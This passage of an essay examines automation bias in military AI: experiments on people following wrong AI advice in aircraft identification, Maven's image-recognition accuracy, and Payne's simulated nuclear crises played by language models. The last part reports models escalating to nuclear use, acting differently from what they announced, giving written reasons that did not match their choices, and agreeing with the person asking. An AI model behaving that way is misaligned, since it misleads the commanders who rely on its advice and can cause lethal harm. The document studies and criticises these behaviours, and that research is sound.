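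Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, goes further and argues that placing a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. In Kahn's example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. A catapult launch is a narrow task that follows known physics, and the Navy has seen the outcome of many launches. Recognising a concealed launcher in an unfamiliar district has none of these advantages, so Kahn's case is strongest where the armed forces can measure how well the system performs.

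Unlike a paper map, software can also record where every item came from with almost no extra work. NATO's standard format for tracking data, for example, can include the source of a measurement as well as an object's identity, position and speed. If the analyst's report had included the identifier of the drone image, the fusion software could have detected the common origin and left the probability at 15 percent. It could also show the date of the depot record next to the date of the image. People keep track of sources and dates less reliably, particularly when they are tired. But a human analyst can answer a question that nobody thought to build into the database, such as why the trucks at this depot have a company's name on their doors.

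Provenance helps less with the other assumptions. It will not add cranes to the label list or reveal the true base rate, and an object that the detector missed has no entry to attach a source to. It could still help reviewers decide which nominations to check. Suppose that the software marks the 120 nominations that rest on a single image or an old record, and that these contain 60 of the 100 errors. If the 20 reviewers spend their hour on these, they catch 48 errors and leave 52, whereas choosing at random leaves about 90. There is a gain only if errors are concentrated in such nominations, and an armed force could find that out only by checking which of its past nominations were wrong.

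## Experiments on how people use military decision aids

The launcher example assumed that reviewers catch either 10 or 80 percent of a machine's errors. To measure the real rate, researchers have to know the right answer and deliberately give people some wrong advice. Two recent experiments did this with the same aircraft-identification task, one with the general public and the other with future US Army officers.

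### An aircraft, ten seconds and a second opinion

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States). The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They started with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback.

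Participants then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer from the image alone. After each answer, a "team member" offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their own.

The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still in training, and its advice was either right or wrong. These three factors gave eight experimental conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer. The nine conditions came up at random and about equally often, so roughly half of the advice was wrong.

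Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They followed a well-tested human analyst most often, but when advisers were still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even an unfinished algorithm as better than a novice who makes human mistakes. The differences were small. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by about three and a half. After AI advice, participants who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

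The curve in the title describes how switching varied with a person's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. On this reading, beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and experts know its limits. However, few participants had a strong background in AI. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that went up to 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

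A change of answer is also a loose measure of automation bias, because someone who corrects a mistake after good advice counts the same as someone who abandons a right answer after bad advice. As a partial check, Horowitz and Kahn's appendix compares changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong among people who had done badly during practice. The share of these changes that were improvements rose from around 50 percent among those with little AI background to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This supports the idea that experts choose better when to switch, but it is weaker evidence on whether people in the middle of the curve rely on AI too much.

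The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is more or less guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Much of the switching in this sample may therefore have been sensible, even when the advice turned out to be wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the general public by arguing that low-ranking personnel usually identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to assume they would perform differently from the public. The repeat of the experiment gives reason to doubt that the two groups perform alike.

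### The same task at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the test in May 2025 to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate. They contacted 529 cadets through a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1 percent of the course points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

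The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right against 52 percent in the comparison group. They also changed their answers little more than half as often. Kahn and colleagues give the rates as 14 against 23 percent in their summary tables but 6.5 against 11.6 percent in the text. They do not explain the difference, but the ratio between the groups is similar in both.

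The cadets switched about as often with an AI adviser (6.5 percent of rounds) as with a human one (6.1 percent). The description of the adviser's testing mattered more. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because the cadets responded to evidence of reliability rather than to the mere fact that a machine was involved.

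In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the one in training. The cadets could not have known this, and outside a laboratory a well-tested system usually is the better one. But a one-sentence description nearly doubled their rate of switching. A targeting officer may get a similar description from a vendor, or from a test office that tried the system in another climate, and it may be just as poor a guide to accuracy in the present conditions.

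### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They report that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Using a statistical model, they also estimated rates of 18.2 and 8.3 percent. The two sets of figures are compatible because they are percentages of different totals.

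The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of 1,592 and 516 trials, which match the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, right or wrong. (The 236 cadets, for example, each played five easier rounds, or 1,180 in all, and an AI advised them in about 44 percent.) But participants could follow wrong advice only in the rounds where the advice was wrong. If that was about half of the advised rounds, as the design implies, the relevant totals are about 796 and 258, and the rates double to about 18 and 8 percent.

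| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI gave | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimated) | 18% | 8% |
| Adjusted rate from the statistical model | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to a right answer that the AI gave | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
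| As a share of rounds with right advice (estimated) | 90% | 89% |

The model covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for attitudes to AI, AI background, practice score, age and sex. Its adjusted rates are close to the simple estimates, so nearly all of the difference between the published pairs comes from their different denominators. The 18 and 8 percent figures are the better measure of how often wrong advice changes a person's mind.

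The difference between the cadets and the public is probably real, but its size is uncertain because only 20 cadet trials ended in this kind of error. The 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. In the model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 percent lower than the public's, with a published margin of error from about 19 to 81 percent lower.

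The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues count a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer, which would also cover participants who already had the right answer. They describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. If the totals include every easier round with AI advice, about 90 percent of the rounds with right advice count as aversion, and in many of these the participant and the AI must have agreed.

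The number of times the AI corrected a mistaken participant depends on how often participants were right at the start, which the paper reports only for the practice rounds. If those scores carried over, the AI corrected mistaken cadets about 59 times, and they refused about 30 of those corrections, or half. The comparison group refused about 304 of 382, or 80 percent. But if the time limit and the hidden features had left both groups right 65 percent of the time, cadets would have refused about 68 percent of corrections and the comparison group about 72 percent. The published counts are therefore consistent with either a large difference in aversion or almost none.

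Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' training reduced automation bias without reducing their reluctance to accept good advice, and that this reluctance was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Their measure does not reliably support either conclusion. They acknowledge part of the problem, which is that the measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

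The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how often a reviewer accepts the machine's answer when it is wrong, which the earlier calculation of wrong approvals needed. A reviewer can switch to the wrong answer, or can have already made the same mistake and take the machine's advice as confirmation. If the cadets were wrong at first in 23 percent of the 258 rounds with wrong advice, as they were in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 59. Adding the 20 rounds in which they switched gives 79, or 31 percent, assuming that nobody abandoned an answer the AI had confirmed. The same calculation for the public gives 66 percent.

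On this estimate, the cadets would have caught about 69 percent of the machine's errors, which is closer to the optimistic 80 percent in the launcher example than to the pessimistic 10 percent. The time limit probably made their first answers worse than in practice, so the true rate may be lower. Most of the errors they missed would be ones they had made themselves, and less automation bias would not have prevented those.

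### Why the cadets resisted wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues think military education probably explains the difference, although they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet the basics of AI and of high-stakes decisions, and cadets expect to use such systems in combat. In an essay published before the results, Kahn argued that armed forces may be better placed than companies to use AI responsibly, because they can shape their users through doctrine and rigorous training.

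The paper's own model offers little support for the part about AI education. The cadets scored higher than the comparison group on the index of AI background (0.41 versus 0.25), but neither this score nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment, so something else about being a cadet must account for most of it.

Skill could explain the difference between the groups, because someone who recognises the wing shape has a reason to overrule the AI that someone guessing lacks. The practice score did not predict errors in the model either, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, and adjusting for the score could easily have missed part of skill's effect. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 percent male and studied at one American academy, while the comparison group was 43 percent male and came from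 nine countries. Cadets who volunteer through a course director may also take a survey more seriously than members of an online panel.

The surveys also took place three years apart, the public's in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that the shape of a wing doesn't depend on the year, and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply is convincing for the task itself but less so for comparisons of attitudes, and they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect greater exposure to the technology since 2022.

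A fairer test of training would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course now or a year later, then compare the two groups. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- or late-career officers. A colonel who approves strikes may have more experience than a cadet, but less familiarity with AI and many more demands on their attention.

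### From the survey to a targeting desk

The cadets in the experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and the survey reminded them of that answer when they made their final choice. Users of Maven may not have this advantage, because an analyst who opens an image sees a box that the software has already drawn. Analysts who have not first made their own judgment have nothing to compare with the software's output, and may accept more of its errors than the cadets did.

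Kahn and colleagues measured bias only in rounds where the cadets could verify the answer by comparing visible features, such as wing shape, with a guide. They excluded the harder rounds, where this was impossible, because following the AI there could not count as a clear mistake. That decision was sound for the experiment, but many target nominations resemble the harder rounds. For example, a guide to visible features cannot show whether a telephone belongs to the man in a car.

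The aircraft was always either friendly or enemy. Participants could not answer "civilian" or "unknown", ask for another image or postpone the decision, as a commander often can. Wrong answers had no consequences, and the cadets earned their bonus for finishing the survey, regardless of accuracy. Real consequences might make people more careful, but fear and fatigue might make them more dependent on the machine.

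Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something the system fails to flag. In the launcher example, the system never flagged ten launchers, and neither study shows whether a cadet would have found them.

Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can produce excessive reliance even if its members have no such tendency. If standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, officers who follow them will rely on it too much because they are obeying orders. An online survey of individuals cannot detect this, and Kahn and colleagues suggest studying it with teams in a laboratory.

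### Whether an aid should describe or recommend

Researchers were testing decision aids on simulated military tasks long before machine learning. An early question was whether an aid should only give its users information or also recommend an answer. Crocoll and Coury compared the two in 1990, using an air-defence task that included identifying aircraft. Some participants received information about an aircraft's status, and others received a recommended identification. Wrong output harmed performance more when it came as a recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues later used this result to support their distinction between automating analysis and automating decisions.

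In 2004, Cummings applied the idea of automation bias to time-critical military systems, including software for redirecting missiles in flight. She argued that once a computer offers a solution, people tend to ignore contradictory information or stop looking for it, and that time pressure makes this worse. This differs from the mistake in the aircraft experiments, where participants had all the relevant evidence in a single image.

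*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) describes an experiment closer to modern targeting. Its 18 participants decided which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. One aid only organised the information, while three others recommended decisions in different forms. The aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Correct advice made decisions faster. When the more reliable aids made a mistake, accuracy fell more with recommendations than with organised information. At the lower reliability, mistakes by both kinds of aid worsened performance.

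The likely reason is that users given information rather than a recommendation must still work through it, and may notice an error as they do. Someone comparing a list of distances and weapon ranges may see that one makes no sense, while someone given a recommended pairing can approve it without looking at the distances. Still, a unit under fire may gain more from the time that correct recommendations save than it loses through occasional errors.

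Professionals face a similar trade-off. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested how well controllers detect conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to come too close. With reliable automation, the controllers detected conflicts sooner and more accurately than they did manually. When the automation was imperfect, their performance fell significantly. There was weak evidence that the automation's missed conflicts did more harm than its false alarms. This would fit Bainbridge's warning that a system should fail obviously, since a false alarm at least draws attention to itself.

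*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment that made the same comparison in emergency medicine, using 12 patient cases. Participants handled three cases without AI, three with information that an AI system had put together, and six with both information and recommendations on blood transfusion and brain surgery. The researchers deliberately made some of the recommendations wrong. They needed enough errors to measure overreliance, but not so many that participants stopped trusting the system.

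The adviser in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time on a question with two possible answers, which made it no more accurate than a coin toss. This produced many errors to study, but no armed force would knowingly field such a system. The more pressing question for Maven or its successors is how people respond when a system that has been right for weeks makes a mistake.

### Reliable aids and rare errors

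People are more likely to miss a decision aid's mistake when the aid rarely makes one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found consistent evidence that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Users of a reliable system learn that checking is nearly always unnecessary, and they don't get the regular reminders to check that an erratic system's mistakes provide.

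In an invented example, an aid produces 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and its users catch 60 of these errors and approve the other 40. The developers then improve the aid until only 20 in 1,000 nominations are wrong, but the users become less careful and catch only four of the 20, or 20 percent. They now approve 16 wrong nominations instead of 40, so the better aid has reduced the total harm, even though each error is twice as likely to get through.

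If conditions change, such as when the army moves to unfamiliar terrain, the error rate might return to 100 in 1,000 while users keep the habits they formed when the aid made fewer errors. At a catch rate of 20 percent, they approve 80 wrong nominations, twice as many as with the original aid. How long this lasts depends on how soon they learn of their mistakes, which in targeting may happen late or never.

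Reliable automation therefore helps while it stays reliable, but an armed force cannot assume that human review will compensate when it does not. The size of the effect in a real headquarters is unknown. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues directly studied the first failure after people had repeatedly used automation that worked correctly. They distinguished wrong advice from missing advice, which the aircraft experiments could not do. Participants do not have time to become complacent in a survey with ten test rounds and a coin-toss adviser.

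The harm done by imperfect advice may also depend on what people know about its basis. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* examined a tool for reassigning surveillance aircraft and other sensors at short notice. The premise was that operators who saw the relevant features of the mission could judge whether the data behind a recommendation suited the situation. Imperfect advice did less harm when that information was on the screen.

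Trust can also collapse for poor reasons. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier evidence that people lose trust when an aid misses or misidentifies something they consider easy. This is sensible if the same things are hard for the machine and the person. But an image model may fail on a tractor that any soldier would recognise and still be better than the soldier at finding a launcher under netting. If the soldier switches the model off after the tractor error, the unit loses help where it most needs it, in finding hidden launchers.

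In an example from Wilson and colleagues, Army operators of the Shadow surveillance drone sometimes reject its highly reliable automatic landing and land it by hand. A manual landing requires a long checklist and gives them more chances to make a mistake.

### Drone operators and the claim to be first

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Wilson and colleagues had already tested 22 operators of unmanned aircraft in the Army's flight simulator at a US Army laboratory. A target-identification system alerted the operators to possible targets, and they had to verify each one. The system was 90 percent accurate, with 10 percent false positives, for some operators and 70 percent accurate, with 30 percent false positives, for the others.

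The laboratory wanted a reliable way to raise and lower trust in later studies, but the difference in accuracy produced no clear difference in trust between the groups. Fatigue did seem to matter, as the most tired operators trusted the accurate system more, and the inaccurate one less, than their more rested colleagues did. This is surprising, since tired people might be expected to be worse at telling good systems from bad ones. But chance could easily explain it, because the 22 people were split across two levels of accuracy and three of fatigue, with fewer than four in each group on average.

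The claim by Kahn and colleagues can therefore be true only in a narrow sense. Wilson and colleagues measured how much operators trusted and used an aid, while the West Point experiment measured whether participants abandoned their own answer for a wrong one. The earlier study was more realistic because its participants did this kind of work for a living, used equipment they knew and had to look for each target themselves. An experiment that combined the two, with experienced operators, a realistic simulator and deliberate errors after a long run of good advice, would be more informative than either.

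Newer studies are moving towards operational tasks. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) examines advice for fighter pilots who control "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a piloted one. The outcome measured is again trust.

The aids in all of these experiments give short answers, such as a label, an alert or a recommended pairing. The one-page reports that language models have prepared for commanders would need a different test. Researchers could remove a crucial sentence from some of the reports, such as one saying that a building may have changed use, and record who opens the source documents. An experiment that only counts how often people change their answers would miss those who relied on the incomplete report, because they would never learn of the doubt and so would have no reason to change their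 answers.

### What service members say about trust

Surveys are cheaper than simulators, reach more people, and can cover systems that do not yet exist. Paul Lushenko has carried out several in the US military. In 2024 he and Robert Sparrow reported on cadets' attitudes to AI in future war, and in 2025 he published a conjoint experiment on AI and trust in the war room. In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people descriptions that differ in several features at once, such as who supervises a system and what it is for, and infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Wood and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lushenko on how AI affects strategic decisions in the US military.

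Kahn and colleagues write that his findings show respondents in some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Their own survey found similarly mixed views among the cadets, who were more inclined than the public to find AI exciting and beneficial and less inclined to call it sinister, but also worried more about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while in the comparison group those who agreed were ahead by 26.6 points.

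These opinions poorly predicted what people did. The cadets doubted that AI is more accurate than humans, but they followed an AI adviser about as often as a human one. Their overall AI trust score was 0.61, slightly above the public's 0.59, but they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. In the statistical model, the trust score did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

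Surveys can show which systems service members would accept and what rules they would want, but researchers have to test people with actual errors to find out how many their review would stop. An officer may sincerely favour strict oversight and still approve a wrong nomination at the end of a long shift.

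## Tests of image recognition and language models as military advisers

The number of wrong nominations that a headquarters approves depends on both the machine's error rate and the reviewers. According to the main public figures for Maven, it identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate falls below 30 percent. Military Times repeated these numbers in 2026 and credited them to Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024, so the test took place in 2024 or earlier. Military Times doesn't give the test's date, the kinds of object, the number of images, or whether the analysts and the software saw the same ones.

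The phrase "correctly identify" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software finds 60 percent of the tanks in a set of images, or that 60 percent of the objects it labels as tanks are tanks. The detector in the launcher example scored 90 percent on the first measure and 15 percent on the second. The phrase could also mean that the software gives 60 percent of all objects the right label. Software that never flagged anything would score 99 percent on that measure in the launcher example, because only one vehicle in a hundred in that region is a launcher.

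If the figures are shares of real targets found, analysts find 84 percent of the targets in the images they open, while the software finds 60 percent. Analysts would have to open about 71 percent of the images to find as many targets as software that scans all of them, and in practice they open far fewer. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year.

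A mediocre detector can thus be useful because of how much it covers. But the comparison leaves out false alarms, and the published figures don't include a rate for them. If analysts look only at what the software has flagged and recognise 84 percent of the real targets there, the combined team finds about 50 targets in 100 (0.60 × 0.84). That is fewer than the software flagged and far fewer than analysts would find with time to view every image.

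### What officials have published since

Newer official figures mostly concern speed, which does not show whether a model's conclusions are correct. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency was responsible for Maven's image recognition, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He went on to say that the best measure of a year's progress is how quickly the models reach a conclusion, and that their delay had improved by 80 percent in a year.

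Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) describes the 80 percent figure as a reduction in the time between an object appearing and being detected. But in the keynote, Whitworth applied it only to the time the models take to process data, which excludes any wait for a satellite to pass overhead or for an image to reach the ground.

Whitworth also mentioned "millions of detects" a day. If one in a hundred were wrong, each million would contain 10,000 mistakes. He seems well aware of the problem, since he told Defense One that his analysts always look for corroboration before claiming a positive identification. His agency has begun to accredit image models, and by May 2025 it had approved two, one of them used in Maven. The process includes a "model card", which normally records a model's purpose and test performance. Published cards could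 supply the conditions missing from the 60 percent figure.

Other official judgments are harder to use. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy". AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the Maven Smart System a "C" in 2024 and said officials would welcome anything better. His grade deserves some weight because the corps helped shape the platform, but it covers the whole system and is therefore weak evidence about image recognition.

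### Snow, camouflage and decoys

Maven's record in new theatres shows how quickly an accuracy figure can go out of date. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. Later versions helped at times, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Yet more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. A detector sensitive enough to find a hidden person will probably also flag many bushes with no one in them.

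In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson tells Jon Bateman about a similar start in Ukraine in 2022. The software had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The targeting cell collected more satellite images and pressed its suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long line of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv. The software began to find targets, and Kraus writes that the corps passed on 267 in a single day at the peak. Retraining evidently made a large difference. But a column of tanks on a road is easy to recognize, and a good score on such images would be weak evidence that the software can find one tank under trees.

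People have to notice that software is failing before they can retrain it, and its confidence score may not reveal the failure. The US Air Force found this in 2021 with an experimental target-recognition program. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, developers trained the program to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle, then testers had it look for several missiles seen from almost directly above. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent.

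If the 90 percent was an average, the wrong answers must also have had high scores. Even if the program was completely confident in every right answer, its confidence in the wrong ones must have averaged about 87 percent. An officer who hid everything below 80 percent would still have seen many of the errors. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology. Developers increasingly add artificial images to their training data. These images can supply missing angles, but they depend on the developers' idea of what an enemy missile looks like in the field.

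Camouflage is a separate problem from weather. Ihor Matviyuk, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. The article cites the Pentagon's figures for Maven as support, but Matviyuk was talking about software on drones at the front, and the lowest Maven figure is for bad weather. Manson also reports that target recognition on board drones has not been successful, and that Maven's algorithms, repurposed for that task, recognised Chinese destroyers only some of the time. Part of the difficulty was fitting the software to many types of drone, a problem that analysts at a desk do not have.

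Decoys add false alarms, whereas camouflage lowers the share of real targets that software finds. In the launcher example, suppose that netting halves the detection rate to 45 percent and the enemy sets out 200 inflatable launchers, of which the detector flags 180. The detector then produces 45 correct flags and 675 false ones, so the share that are correct falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent. Because the total rises from 585 to 720, an officer who judged the system by the number of flags would think it had improved, although it was finding half as many launchers.

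Unlike snow, an enemy can adapt to Maven, for example by changing the netting or moving the decoys after seeing which vehicles get hit. A test score from before the war would not reflect these changes. An enemy who expects a radar check can also add metal to an inflatable launcher.

According to Manson, some planners argue that in a war at sea, if commercial ships have had time to leave an area, everything left in it is hostile, so an algorithm only has to detect that something is there. This argument relies on a high base rate of hostile vessels. If nine vessels in ten are hostile, a system that flags every vessel as hostile will be right 90 percent of the time without recognising anything. Its accuracy then depends on whether the fishing boats and friendly ships have left, which the image software cannot establish.

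### Language models in simulated crises

Whether an image shows a truck is a question with a right answer, even if nobody at headquarters knows it, but language models are asked broader questions. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the imagery agency, told Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Probasco and colleagues describe product demonstrations of something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about a country, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to a drone. Each of these tasks would need its own test, and Probasco and colleagues worry that operators will be tempted to use a system they can talk to like a companion for tasks that nobody has tested.

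Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises two experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and they did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. Payne objects that such studies mostly used single decisions or simple payoffs, which gave neither side time to build a reputation.

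Payne's own simulation lasted longer. Three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, but showed the models only a description in words.

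Before acting, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack. Only the side affected knew about the accident. Twelve games had an explicit deadline, and nine had only a 40-turn limit.

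The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model appears 14 times, because a game against its own copy counts as two appearances.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats or higher | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14, both by accident |
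| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The first row may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne puts tactical use at 450 on his ladder and the threat of a strategic strike at 850. If he counted every action at or above 450, as his label suggests, he also counted models that threatened a strategic strike without having used a nuclear weapon.

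Chance could also explain much of the difference between the models. The 95 percent confidence interval is 57 to 98 percent for Claude's 12 of 14 and 35 to 87 percent for GPT-5.2's 9 of 14. Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk" and Gemini "the madman". These labels are based partly on the models' written reasoning and on how often their actions matched their announcements. Gemini's actions matched 50 percent of the time, compared with 72 to 75 percent for the other models.

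GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is harder to attribute to chance. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a government about to fall, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them, and he has put his code online.

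The ladder also had eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of them. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. The models de-escalated only by reducing the violence.

### Warnings, confidence and reasons

Payne's transcripts also show how a summary of a language model's analysis could mislead a commander. The games produced about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 per player per turn, and a staff with several documents of that length would want a summary. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might mask preparations for a strategic strike, but it formally forecast only a nuclear threat. The game ended on that turn in all-out nuclear war. A one-line report of the forecast would have left out the warning about a strike.

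Payne cites this as a catastrophic failure of prediction and writes in a footnote that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. But according to his results section, GPT-5.2 chose a "Final Nuclear Warning" and the accident mechanism turned it into war. By that account, Gemini's forecast was close to GPT-5.2's actual choice but did not anticipate the accident. Real crises also have accidents, so the warning would still have been worth passing on.

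In a second game, Claude's confident assessment proved wrong. With two turns left, it held a large territorial lead, described itself as "close to total victory" and suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude had some reason for confidence, since it had been the most accurate forecaster in the games without deadlines, missing by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. (An error of 85 points is more than half the distance from the starting position to the first nuclear alert, but only a fifth of the distance from tactical use to a strategic threat.) Claude relied on a pattern that had held until then and gave no sign that a deadline might break it.

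A model's written reasons are equally hard to use as evidence. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. A commander who read that sentence might assume the model had allowed for the risk, although nothing in its choice suggests that it had.

Payne calls the models' strategic reasoning "direct observation" and denies that he is reading human thought into it. But he directly observed only text, and a model may write an assessment before it chooses an action without the assessment causing the choice. A tester could check this by editing the assessment, for example by deleting the passage about the opponent's weakness, and seeing whether the action changes. If it stays the same, the deleted reason probably did not affect the choice.

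Sometimes an observer misreads an accurate explanation. On the last turn of another game, GPT-5.2 described its move as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". "Limited" is an odd word for an expanded nuclear campaign, but Payne's own figures show that the model announced such a campaign and chose exactly that, and that an accident then escalated it to all-out nuclear war. Payne still treats the result as a sudden strike by a model that had spent 18 turns appearing harmless. Anyone investigating a real decision from an AI system's written reasons could make a similar mistake without a separate log of what the system recommended and what happened afterwards.

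Two other problems depend on how the user words the question. Manson told Bateman that algorithms tend to agree with the person asking. If a colonel writes "I think the convoy is preparing to attack, do you agree?", the answer may reflect the colonel's opinion as much as the intelligence. Framing can also change the advice, as Lamparth and colleagues found in their crisis scenario, and the deadline may have changed GPT-5.2's advice in the same way. Military requests often include deadlines, and an officer who adds "we need a decision by six" just to hurry the answer might also change it.

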